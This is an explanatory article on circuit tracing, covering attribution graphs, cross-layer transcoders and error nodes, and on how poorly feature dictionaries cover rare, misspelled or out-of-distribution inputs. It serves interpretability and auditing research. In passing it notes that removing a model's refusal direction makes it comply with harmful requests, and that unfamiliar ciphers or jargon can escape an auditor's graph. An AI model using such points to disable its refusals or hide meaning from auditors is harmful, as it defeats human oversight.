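# How well circuit tracing covers unusual and out-of-distribution inputs

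## How circuit tracing explains a model's answer to one prompt

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining how a language model produced a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. A researcher picks a prompt and one piece of the model's reply, and the method produces an *attribution graph*. The graph connects the prompt to the output through internal units, many with labels a person can understand, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". Arrows join the units, and the number on each arrow gives the strength of one unit's effect on another.

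Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published circuit tracing in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the procedure and tests it mainly on "18L", a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

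The labelled units never account for the whole computation. The graph represents what they miss as *error nodes*, which affect the output like the other nodes but have no labels and no incoming connections. Without knowing how the graph is built, it is hard to reason about how much of the computation ends up in error nodes when a prompt is obscure, misspelled or deliberately garbled.

In the standard example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence as its prompt, *Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is*, and the model correctly continued with "Austin". A person would probably answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. We can't tell from the output alone whether the model did something similar or had memorized a near-identical sentence.

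### What a transformer does with the prompt

Haiku is a transformer, as are most current language models. It splits text into *tokens* (words, word fragments, special characters) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. The vector starts out as the token's *embedding*, a learned vector that stands for that token, and every layer of the model then adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, one layer does this:

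$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The input to a late layer is a sum of contributions from earlier components, so it makes sense to ask how much each component contributed.

*Attention* moves information between positions. Each attention head first computes an attention pattern, a table of weights for how much each position takes from each earlier one. It then copies a transformed version of the earlier positions' vectors in those proportions. Computing the pattern is nonlinear, but the copying is linear once the pattern is given.

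An *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, which maps the vector $h$ to a much larger set of *neurons*, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each, and projects the result back down. Barez and colleagues describe MLP layers as often retrieving facts, which would make them the likely place for a step such as "Dallas is in Texas". *Layer normalization* rescales the vector before each component by dividing it by a measure of its size.

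At the last position, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. For the Dallas prompt, "Austin" has the highest probability.

### From neurons to features

Looking at which neurons are active mostly fails to explain an MLP layer, because neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and so must spread each concept across many of them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) also note in *circuit-tracer* that neuron activations are often non-zero, so it is hard to tell when a neuron is actively firing.

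Circuit tracing therefore trains a second network to describe the MLP layers in better units, called *features*. A feature is active on few inputs and often matches a concept that a person can name. The full set of features learned for a model is its *dictionary*, and a concept with no feature in the dictionary can't appear in any graph. A *sparse autoencoder* only rewrites the model's activations at one point as a sum of a few features, while a *transcoder* predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer's computation. Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), in which each feature takes its input at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

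Write $x^\ell$ for the residual stream that the features of layer $\ell$ receive, and $y^\ell$ for the output of the original MLP there. The CLT's encoder computes the feature activations

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell\right)$$

Each row of $W_{enc}^\ell$ is a detector for one feature, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero while leaving the rest alone. The decoder then adds up what all features so far contribute to the layer's output:

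$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature in layer 5 has separate decoder vectors for the MLP outputs of layer 5 and each later layer. This makes explanations shorter. Models tend to amplify the same information repeatedly across layers, and a single-layer transcoder needs a new copy of the feature each time. On an analogy prompt about Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues used per-layer transcoders and found a seven-step path made up only of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed all of them into features at layer 1.

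Training minimizes the sum of two losses. One is the reconstruction error:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \left\|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\right\|^2$$

The other is a penalty for having many features active:

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^\ell\|\,a_i^\ell\right)$$

Here $i$ runs over the features of a layer, $\|W_{dec,i}^\ell\|$ is the norm of feature $i$'s concatenated decoder vectors, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings the researcher chooses. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty comes close to counting the active features. Multiplying by the decoder norm prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

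The two losses conflict because activating more features improves the reconstruction but makes it harder to read, so keeping it sparse leaves some error even on ordinary text. The largest CLT for 18L had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

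Both losses are also averages over the training text, which is about 16 billion tokens for the largest Haiku CLT. A concept that hardly ever occurs in that text contributes very little to either loss, so training does little to make the CLT learn a feature for it.

A bigger dictionary helps, but training it takes a lot of compute. A CLT for a model with $L$ layers needs $L$ encoders and $L(L+1)/2$ decoders, so its size grows with the square of the depth. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's open model, takes about 210 hours on an H100 (a high-end AI chip). For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and more training text, they estimated 3,844 hours. Barez and colleagues (2026) suggest that few studies have used CLTs partly because they are hard to train at scale.

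### Two replacement models

A trained CLT can be used to build a *replacement model*, in which the reconstructions $\hat{y}^\ell$ replace the original model's MLP layers. Attention runs as usual. Nothing corrects the reconstruction errors, and they compound because an error at one layer changes the input to the next, where the CLT then runs on activations unlike any in its training data.

The replacement model is a rather mediocre copy of the original. On a varied set of text snippets, the one built from the largest 18L CLT had the same top next token as the original in about 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately made this test harder than average by keeping only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to filter out uninteresting ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses "reconstruction" for how well the transcoder approximates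 the MLP outputs, and "replacement" for how well the substituted model approximates the original as a whole. Good reconstruction at every layer doesn't guarantee good replacement.

Researchers can't explain the original model's answers using a copy that disagrees with it half the time. So for each prompt they study, they build a *local replacement model*, a patched version of the copy that is valid only for that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) explains the steps clearly.

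1. Run the original model on the prompt and record everything: the MLP outputs, the attention patterns, the denominators in the layer normalizations.
2. Replace each MLP with its transcoder reconstruction plus an error term, $e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$, one for every layer and token position.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators, i.e. treat them as constants with the recorded values.

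The local replacement model matches the original exactly on this prompt, in every activation and every logit. This is because the first layer receives the same input as in the original, and the new MLP output is $\hat{y}^1 + (y^1 - \hat{y}^1) = y^1$. The second layer therefore also receives the same input as in the original, the same cancellation happens there, and so on up to the logits.

The argument holds for any $\hat{y}$. If the dictionary were empty, $\hat{y}^\ell$ would be zero everywhere and each error term would equal the whole MLP output. The match would still be perfect, but the explanation would consist entirely of error. An exact match is therefore no evidence that the features are good. The dictionary determines only how $y^\ell$ is divided between features and error.

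The local replacement model also matches the original model only on the unaltered prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. If a researcher changes a feature's activation in the local replacement model, the error terms stay at their recorded values, but the corresponding part of the original model's computation might well have changed too.

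### Edges, and why nothing flows into an error node

Freezing the attention patterns and normalization denominators leaves the threshold on each feature as the only nonlinearity. A feature's activation before that threshold (its *pre-activation*) is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows information arriving from another position but not why the model attended to that position.

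The nodes of the graph are the token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output logits. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

which is the activation of the source on this prompt times a linear weight. To get $w_{s\to t}$, take the vectors that $s$ adds to the residual stream, follow them along every linear route to the target (straight up the stream, or sideways through the copying part of attention heads), and measure how far what arrives lines up with the encoder vector of $t$. As a formula:

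$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

where $J$ is the matrix that collects all those routes. In practice one backward pass through the frozen model, starting from $t$, delivers the weights of all edges into $t$ at once.

Suppose a "Texas" feature has a pre-activation of 6, and the graph attributes 3.5 of this to "Dallas" features, 0.5 to a feature for the word "state", and 2 to error nodes. We can trace the first 4 units further back. For example, the "Dallas" features have incoming edges that lead back to the token "Dallas". We can't trace the remaining 2 units any further, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

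Tracing backward stops at an error node because the local replacement model treats the error term, which is the difference between two recorded vectors, as a constant. The term has no encoder, so there is no vector against which to measure input from earlier nodes, and the graph has no edges into it. It does have an output, because it is added to the residual stream, where later features and logits receive it like any other contribution. Ameisen and colleagues say that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". This is true of the graph but not of the model, because the original MLP computed the missing part from its input. The error therefore depends on the prompt in some way that the graph doesn't record.

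### The Dallas graph, pruned, grouped and tested

A complete graph is unreadable. With something like a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. *Pruning* cuts this down by ranking nodes according to their influence on the output, including influence through intermediate nodes. The calculation takes the absolute value of every edge, scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and calls the resulting matrix $M$. The total over paths of every length is then

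$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

and a node's influence is its entry in $B$ for the output logit (averaged by probability if there are several logits). By default the algorithm keeps the top nodes that together hold 80% of the influence, and then the top edges that hold 98% of what remains. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues are open about the thresholds being arbitrary. For one acronym prompt, a node threshold of 0.95 left 236 nodes, the default 55, and 0.7 only 27. The same influence matrix underlies the scores that summarize how much of a graph rests on error nodes.

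Researchers then label the features, largely by hand. They name each feature after looking at the text snippets that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it promotes, and they group features that play the same part on this prompt into a *supernode*. In the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues formed supernodes for "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", among others. The resulting diagram has one path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", another from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin", and a direct path from "Dallas" to "say Austin". The model therefore seems to use both two-step reasoning and something more like memorized association.

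This explanation describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Haiku itself, after they had fixed their feature labels and groupings. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features stayed about the same, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

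Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt gives a graph of the same shape, with "California" where "Texas" was. To test the explanation, Lindsey and colleagues went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, though some needed a stronger intervention.

Some of the agreement between the interventions and the graph is built into the method. The interventions hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, and within that range the direct effect of one feature on another is the same sum that defined the edge, so it almost has to match. The knock-on effects further along are more informative, especially the change in the answer. Setting a feature to zero was often not enough to change the output. The experimenters frequently had to push activations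 to negative multiples of their original values, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is because their interventions capture only part of the mechanism. For the Dallas prompt, I think the evidence for a "Texas" step is strong, but we can infer less from it about how much else was going on.

### Tools for making such graphs

Hanna and colleagues released circuit-tracer, an open-source Python library for the method, and repeated the Dallas experiment on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 with a CLT of 2.5 million features. They multiplied the activations of the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303.

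The library needs a trained dictionary for each model. Version 0.5.0, which a fork of the project uploaded to the public index of Python packages, came with the following list on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page as of May 2026:

| Model | Parameters | Dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2B | per-layer transcoders; CLTs with 426,000 and 2.5 million features |
| Llama-3.2 | 1B | per-layer transcoders; one CLT |
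| Qwen-3 | 0.6B to 14B | per-layer transcoders |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | one CLT |
| Gemma-3 | 270M to 27B | per-layer transcoders |

Most of these are per-layer transcoders, which take less compute to train than CLTs. Either type gives a graph built in the same way, including the error nodes. Hanna and Ameisen used the Qwen-3 set, with 163,840 features per layer, and report that generating a graph takes from a few seconds on the smallest model to a minute or two on the 14B model.

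People can use circuit-tracer without writing code through Neuronpedia, a website that runs it in the browser. When Hanna and colleagues' paper came out in November 2025, the site produced graphs on demand for Gemma-2 (2B) and Qwen-3 (4B), and a language model wrote the feature labels.

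## What makes an input unusual, and for which model

Researchers call an input *out-of-distribution* when it is unlike the examples in some training set. Whether the term applies depends on the set, and circuit tracing involves at least two, the model's and the CLT's. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for password-stealing malware, typed with scrambled letters and erratic capitals, as out-of-distribution "relative to typical prompts". Its graph consisted mostly of error nodes over the scrambled text. But Haiku refused the request, so it presumably extracted enough of the meaning to react sensibly. The prompt seems to have been a bigger problem for the CLT than for the model.

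### Three distributions

The language model has its own training text. For a chat model, this includes pretraining text, mostly from the web, and the conversations developers later use to turn the model into an assistant.

Developers train the dictionary on separate text, which they often try to match to the model's training text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model of March 2024, on a mixture very similar to Sonnet's pretraining data. Even if the mixtures match perfectly, the dictionary is usually trained on much less text. If a concept occurs once in a billion tokens, the 16 billion tokens used to train the largest Haiku CLT would contain about 16 examples of it, while a language model trained on, say, ten trillion tokens would have seen about 10,000.

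The third distribution consists of the activations that the CLT receives when the replacement model runs on its own outputs. Errors build up from layer to layer, so these activations differ from the CLT's training data even when the input text is ordinary.

Attribution graphs avoid that problem because they include error terms. The problem does affect the test in which the replacement model agreed with the original only about half the time. A disagreement in that test could come from a poor reconstruction of the original activations, from the drift that follows, or from both. Interventions can also reintroduce the problem. If a researcher multiplies a feature's activation by −4, later layers receive activations that probably no text would produce.

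### Familiar to the model, familiar to the dictionary

For a given prompt, the model's training text and the dictionary's training text allow four combinations.

| | Familiar to the dictionary | Unfamiliar to the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to the model** | The Dallas prompt | A London borough that the model can name but that has no feature |
| **Unfamiliar to the model** | Chat transcripts in a model without chat training, with a dictionary trained on such transcripts | A message in a cipher that its sender invented yesterday |

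Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, and tens of streets in many of them. But in their largest dictionary, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

A kind of text can also be more common in a dictionary's training data than in the model's, although this happens less often. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on a base model's activations on chat transcripts. A base model has been through pretraining but not chat training.

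The hardest inputs for an auditor are those that the model handles well but the dictionary represents poorly. When an input is unusual for both, the model's output is often bad, so the auditor can at least see that something is wrong. But suppose the model can follow a conversation in obscure jargon for which the dictionary has no features. The model's answers look fine, so the auditor can't tell from them that the graph contains nothing corresponding to the jargon's meaning.

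A model may be competent on unfamiliar input, for example by generalizing to a cipher that appears nowhere in its training text. An outsider can test competence by running the model, but checking familiarity would require both sets of training text, which companies rarely publish.

### Rare concepts, odd spellings and other kinds of strangeness

The simplest kind of unusual input mentions a rare concept, such as an obscure mineral or a side street in Camden, but has ordinary grammar and spelling. The dictionary is likely to lack only a feature for that concept.

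Scrambled spelling can make an input unusual even when the concept is as common as "passwords". The usual token for the word is missing, so the model has to piece the word together from fragments. To show how it does this, a graph needs features for combining the fragments as well as for the concept.

Even an ordinary typo may not have a single feature that covers it in every context. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Sonnet that was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. The feature responded to many kinds of coding error, including division by zero.

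Some inputs combine common concepts in a rare way. These should be easier, because a dictionary can represent the combination by adding up the features of its parts. For example, Templeton and colleagues explain that a feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Similarly, Ameisen and colleagues' graph for the acronym of a fictional organization used features for the individual words in its name.

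A transcoder has to represent a combination of concepts and also predict what the MLP layer computes from it. If the MLP's response to two concepts together differs from the sum of its responses to each one alone, features for the separate concepts won't reproduce the combined response.

Rare languages are a mixed case because some features work across languages, but a dictionary would still need separate features for a language's own grammar and word-building. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Sonnet was the most active feature, on average, on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. This is a favorable test, since none of these languages is rare and the sentence is about a famous landmark. Similarly, some of the features that Templeton and colleagues found using Python code carried over to Java, but not to more distant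 programming languages such as Haskell.

An unusual format can worsen an SAE's reconstruction even when the subject is familiar. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, adapted SAEs to physics and tested them on physics papers and on physics questions written as instructions. When they made several training passes over a small sample of papers, reconstruction improved on the papers but got worse on the instructions. They suspect the SAE had adapted to the text's template instead of its physics.

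A feature that tracks a concept in one kind of text may not track it in another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for features in Google's Gemma 2 models that track whether a question is answerable. These features transferred inconsistently to question sets from other domains.

A single prompt can be unusual in several of these ways at once, and each may need a different fix. More features should help with prompts about rare minerals, but it is less clear that they would help with scrambled letters.

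### Why dictionaries miss what is rare

Training spends a dictionary's limited number of features where they reduce the average error most, and a toy calculation shows how strongly this counts against rare concepts. Suppose concept $i$ occurs in a fraction $p_i$ of tokens. Without a feature for it, each occurrence adds an error of 1. With a feature, each occurrence adds only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, which is less than 1. If $S$ is the set of concepts that have features, the average loss is

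$$L = \sum_{i \in S} p_i\,\lambda + \sum_{i \notin S} p_i$$

Giving concept $i$ a feature lowers the loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so with room for $N$ features, the loss is lowest when they represent the $N$ most frequent concepts. A feature for a concept that occurs once in a million tokens lowers the loss a thousand times as much as a feature for one that occurs once in a billion, regardless of which concept an auditor cares about.

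In practice, concepts overlap, some cause larger errors than others, and training may not find the best allocation. Still, when Templeton and colleagues tested this in May 2024, a concept's frequency predicted quite well whether it had a feature. They had trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Many features were *dead*, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest SAE, 65% were dead, which left about 12 million live ones.

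The researchers chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they ran a short prompt through the model, took the five most active features on the last token, and had Sonnet write an explanation of each feature. A person then judged whether any of the explanations specifically identified the concept. To estimate how often a concept appears in the SAE's training data, they searched a stand-in for that data for the concept's name with a space on either side. This gives some false matches, e.g. for the element lead.

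Elements with many mentions in the data almost always had a feature, and elements with few or none did not. The other categories followed the same pattern. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a feature was slightly below

$$p_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

where $N_{\text{live}}$ is the number of live features. For the largest SAE, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. When the experimenters rescaled frequency by the number of live features, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided. By extrapolation, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

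This rule of thumb is useful, but it comes from SAEs at one layer of an old model. A CLT spreads its features over all layers, so the numbers may not carry over. We also can't tell from this test whether the SAEs' training data or Sonnet's matters, because the two were so similar. The SAEs may have lacked features for rare elements because their training sample contained few examples, or because Sonnet itself represented those elements only faintly. Several broader features may also together identify a concept that has no feature of its own.

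Whether an SAE learns a particular feature also depends partly on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a feedforward (MLP) layer of Llama 3 8B, that differed only in the random seed used to set their initial weights. The SAEs shared just 30% of their features. So a concept with no feature isn't necessarily rare, because another training run on the same text might have learned one for it.

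### The same model with different training text

Kissane and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the dictionary's training text from the model's. They trained two SAEs on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small open chat model, using identical settings, with 32,768 features and 400 million tokens each. They trained one on the Pile, a large public text collection that is mostly not conversation, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations. They put both kinds of text into the model's chat format.

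Each SAE did somewhat better on the kind of text it was trained on. On conversations, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance in the activations and the Pile SAE explained 75%. On the Pile, the chat SAE explained 74% and the Pile SAE explained 81%.

The gap was much wider for the *refusal direction*, which matters to safety. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, and removing it makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to reconstruct this direction better than the chat SAE did with one.

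The top features also responded to different things. Two of the chat SAE's top three were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. One of the Pile SAE's top three responded to line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile SAE feature that best matched the refusal direction was a broad one that seemed to mean "referring to harm". Kissane and colleagues suggest that the Pile contains plenty of harmful text but few harmful instructions, so using one of only 32,768 features for such instructions would be inefficient.

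An auditor who looked only at explained variance would see a difference of six percentage points and might well miss this.

Kissane and colleagues also trained SAEs on the base version of Qwen, before its chat training. The SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. The dictionary's training text mattered more here than which version of the model supplied the activations. The experiment used one tiny model and one SAE per condition, so it's weak evidence about how large the effect would be in a model like Haiku. But it shows that a dictionary can lack a concept that affects the model's behavior.

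### Larger dictionaries

One response is to train bigger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with between 300,000 and 10 million features for their 18-layer model and compared the resulting graphs on pretraining-style prompts. Adding features increased the share of a graph that the features accounted for, with "large but diminishing returns", and switching from per-layer transcoders to CLTs brought a bigger improvement. These results are averages over fairly ordinary text, so they mostly reflect frequent concepts.

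Covering rarer concepts takes much more compute. If each feature needs a fixed number of examples, as Templeton and colleagues suppose, the training text has to grow in proportion to the number of features, and compute grows with the product of features and text. Covering concepts that are ten times rarer would then take about ten times as many features and ten times as much text, or about a hundred times the compute.

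Some of the extra capacity also goes unused or goes to finer distinctions among common things. Going from 4 million to 34 million features made the Sonnet SAE eight times as large but gave it only about four times as many live features, because so many were dead. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. But the larger SAEs also added new concepts, such as a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest SAE.

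Combining several SAEs may work better than training one larger SAE with the same total number of features. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) compared the two approaches at similar sparsity and found that the combinations reconstructed activations better. One of their methods trains each new SAE on whatever the previous ones failed to reconstruct, which might help with rare concepts. However, they trained and tested on text from the Pile for the reconstruction comparison, so the improvement isn't evidence about inputs unlike the Pile.

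### Broader training text and Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2, a collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, is a large public attempt to cover both web text and chat. Google DeepMind (2025) announced it in December 2025. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes SAEs and per-layer transcoders for every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Most of these dictionaries have between 16,000 and 256,000 features, but some SAEs at selected layers have up to a million. CLTs are available only for the two smallest models (270 million and 1 billion parameters).

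The developers first trained the dictionaries on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text. They then continued training them for the chat versions of the models, using user prompts from two public sets of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant. The Gemma models generated the replies, so the dictionaries learned from activations on the sort of answers those models give.

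The Qwen results suggest that this would help with refusals and the chat format. It probably helps less with an invented cipher or a language that few people used in those conversations. McDougall and colleagues don't settle the question, because they ran their evaluations on pretraining-type text unless they noted otherwise, and they report no scores for deliberately unusual inputs. They hope others will study how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice, which they list among the open problems.

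Developers can also add extra text on a subject they care about to an SAE's training data. Kissane and colleagues recount a claim by Bricken and colleagues that an SAE learned more features related to bioweapons after they added a disproportionate amount of synthetic text on the subject. Developers must know in advance what they are worried about to do this.

### Specialized dictionaries

Muhamed and colleagues went further and trained an SAE for one subject. For physics, they started with an existing SAE for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The SAE had 16,384 features and was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They took just 9,200 tokens from physics papers and used *dense retrieval*, a search method that compares texts by meaning, to find 13.9 million similar tokens in OpenWebText. Then they continued training the SAE on the retrieved tokens.

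To test whether this helped with rare terms, they listed the ten output tokens that each feature promotes most and checked which tokens from the physics papers appeared on at least one list. With about 100 features active per token in both SAEs, the specialized SAE covered a considerably larger share of the rare tokens than one that had continued training on all of OpenWebText. An output token is only a rough stand-in for a concept, but the additional tokens were often specific to physics.

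They also changed the loss so that common examples would dominate it less. Ordinary training minimizes the average of the losses $L_i$ over $N$ examples. The *tilted* loss is

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

The tilted loss approaches the ordinary average as $t$ approaches 0, and the largest single loss as $t$ grows. Suppose three examples have a loss of 1 and a fourth, containing something rare, has a loss of 5. The ordinary average gives each example 25% of the weight in the next training step. With $t = 1$, the fourth example gets about 95%. Muhamed and colleagues report that the tilted loss improves the detection of rare concepts, but that the resulting features are less specific and give less precise control.

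They also tested whether specialization helps with a practical task. They trained a classifier on biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, then used SAEs for Pythia-70M, a tiny language model, to try to remove the gender information the classifier had learned to rely on. They specialized the SAEs using five example biographies and 8 million retrieved tokens. Compared with general SAEs, the specialized ones raised accuracy by 12.5% on the group with the lowest accuracy, for example male nurses.

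These are SAEs rather than transcoders, so a researcher couldn't put them straight into an attribution graph, though nothing obvious prevents someone from training transcoders the same way. The greater difficulty is that specialization needs examples and a supply of similar text. An auditor who finds a puzzling exchange in technical jargon could use it as the starting sample and might well find millions of related tokens, but would find no similar text for a cipher that its sender invented yesterday.

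## Measuring how much of a computation a graph explains

A bigger or better-matched dictionary should leave less of a model's computation to error nodes, but how large the improvement looks depends on the measure. Some measures score the transcoder, others score a single graph, and one is the researchers' impression of how often the method helped them. Two papers from March 2025, one by Ameisen and colleagues and one by Lindsey and colleagues, introduced most of these measures and are still the source of the best-known values.

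### Reconstruction error

*Normalized reconstruction error* compares the transcoder's output $\hat{y}$ with the MLP output $y$ that it is supposed to match. It usually has the form

$$\text{error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \hat{y}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y\|^2}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many tokens. A perfect transcoder scores 0, and one that always outputs zero scores 1. Some researchers subtract the mean of $y$ in the denominator. One minus the result is then the *explained variance*.

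The errors of about 11.5% for 18L and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku are averages across layers for the largest CLT of each model. If these are shares of squared length, as is usual, they understate the length of the missed part relative to the MLP output. The square root of 0.217 is 0.47, so the part that the Haiku CLT misses is typically almost half as long as the MLP output. For 18L it is about a third as long.

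An average over ordinary tokens is a poor guide to the error on a rare one. If the error is 20% on 99 tokens out of 100 and 90% on the last, the average is only 20.7%, even though the features miss nearly everything about that last token.

The measure also treats every part of the MLP output alike, whether or not later layers use it. This is how two dictionaries for Qwen could differ by only six percentage points in explained variance on conversations, even though one represented the refusal direction far better.

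Even a low error doesn't prove that the features correspond to anything the model has learned. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) cites a finding by Heap and colleagues that sparse autoencoders can get similar reconstruction scores on trained transformers and ones with random weights.

### Agreement on the next token

The replacement model built from the largest 18L CLT predicted the same next token as the original model in 50% of cases, but the test used only snippets where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence.

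Both parts of that condition affect the figure. Leaving out confident predictions probably lowers it, since many of those are easy, such as the last word of a stock phrase. Leaving out the original model's mistakes removes many snippets about obscure subjects, where a small model is often wrong. The 50% is therefore not a reliable estimate for text in general, and it is even less reliable for unusual text.

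Ameisen and colleagues call this a "hard" evaluation because a single bad reconstruction anywhere in the network can ruin the answer. It is also crude, because it compares only each model's most likely token. The two models count as agreeing if the original gives "Austin" 79% and the replacement model gives it 30%, with "Dallas" second at 29%, but they count as disagreeing if the probabilities of two tokens move from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%.

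The bigger limitation is that an attribution graph describes the local replacement model, whose error terms force it to match the original model. We need to look at the graph to find out how much of it depends on those error terms.

### The influence matrix

Graph scores use the same influence matrix as pruning, $B = (I - A)^{-1} - I$. Ameisen and colleagues write $A$ for the matrix called $M$ above. The entry $A_{t,s}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes directly from node $s$. $B_{t,s}$ is the total strength of all paths from $s$ to $t$, where the strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Below, $I_s$ denotes node $s$'s influence on the output.

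A node's influence is the probability that a random walk backward through the graph reaches it. The walk starts at the output and moves to one of its inputs, chosen at random with probability equal to that input's share. It repeats this step from each new node until it reaches a token or an error node, where it has to stop.

The pseudocode in the appendix to *Circuit Tracing* differs from the main text. It multiplies $B$ by a column of output weights, which gives the outputs' influence on each node. Outputs influence nothing, so the result is zero for every node. The main text correctly averages the rows of $B$ that belong to the outputs, so the difference looks like a mistake in the pseudocode.

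On a sample of 20 prompts, a feature's influence predicted the effect of removing it better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. This is some support for weighting nodes by influence, although the sample is small.

### Replacement and completeness, on a small graph

The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that goes back to the prompt:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{s \in \text{tokens}} I_s}{\sum_{s \in \text{tokens}} I_s + \sum_{s \in \text{errors}} I_s}$$

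This is the probability that the backward walk ends at a token and not at an error node.

The *completeness score* looks at one node at a time. For each node $t$ that has inputs, let $e_t$ be the share of its input that comes from error nodes. Then

$$C = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

Nothing comes after the output, so $B$ gives it no influence. The calculation here gives it a weight of 1 instead, as Ameisen and colleagues do when they prune edges.

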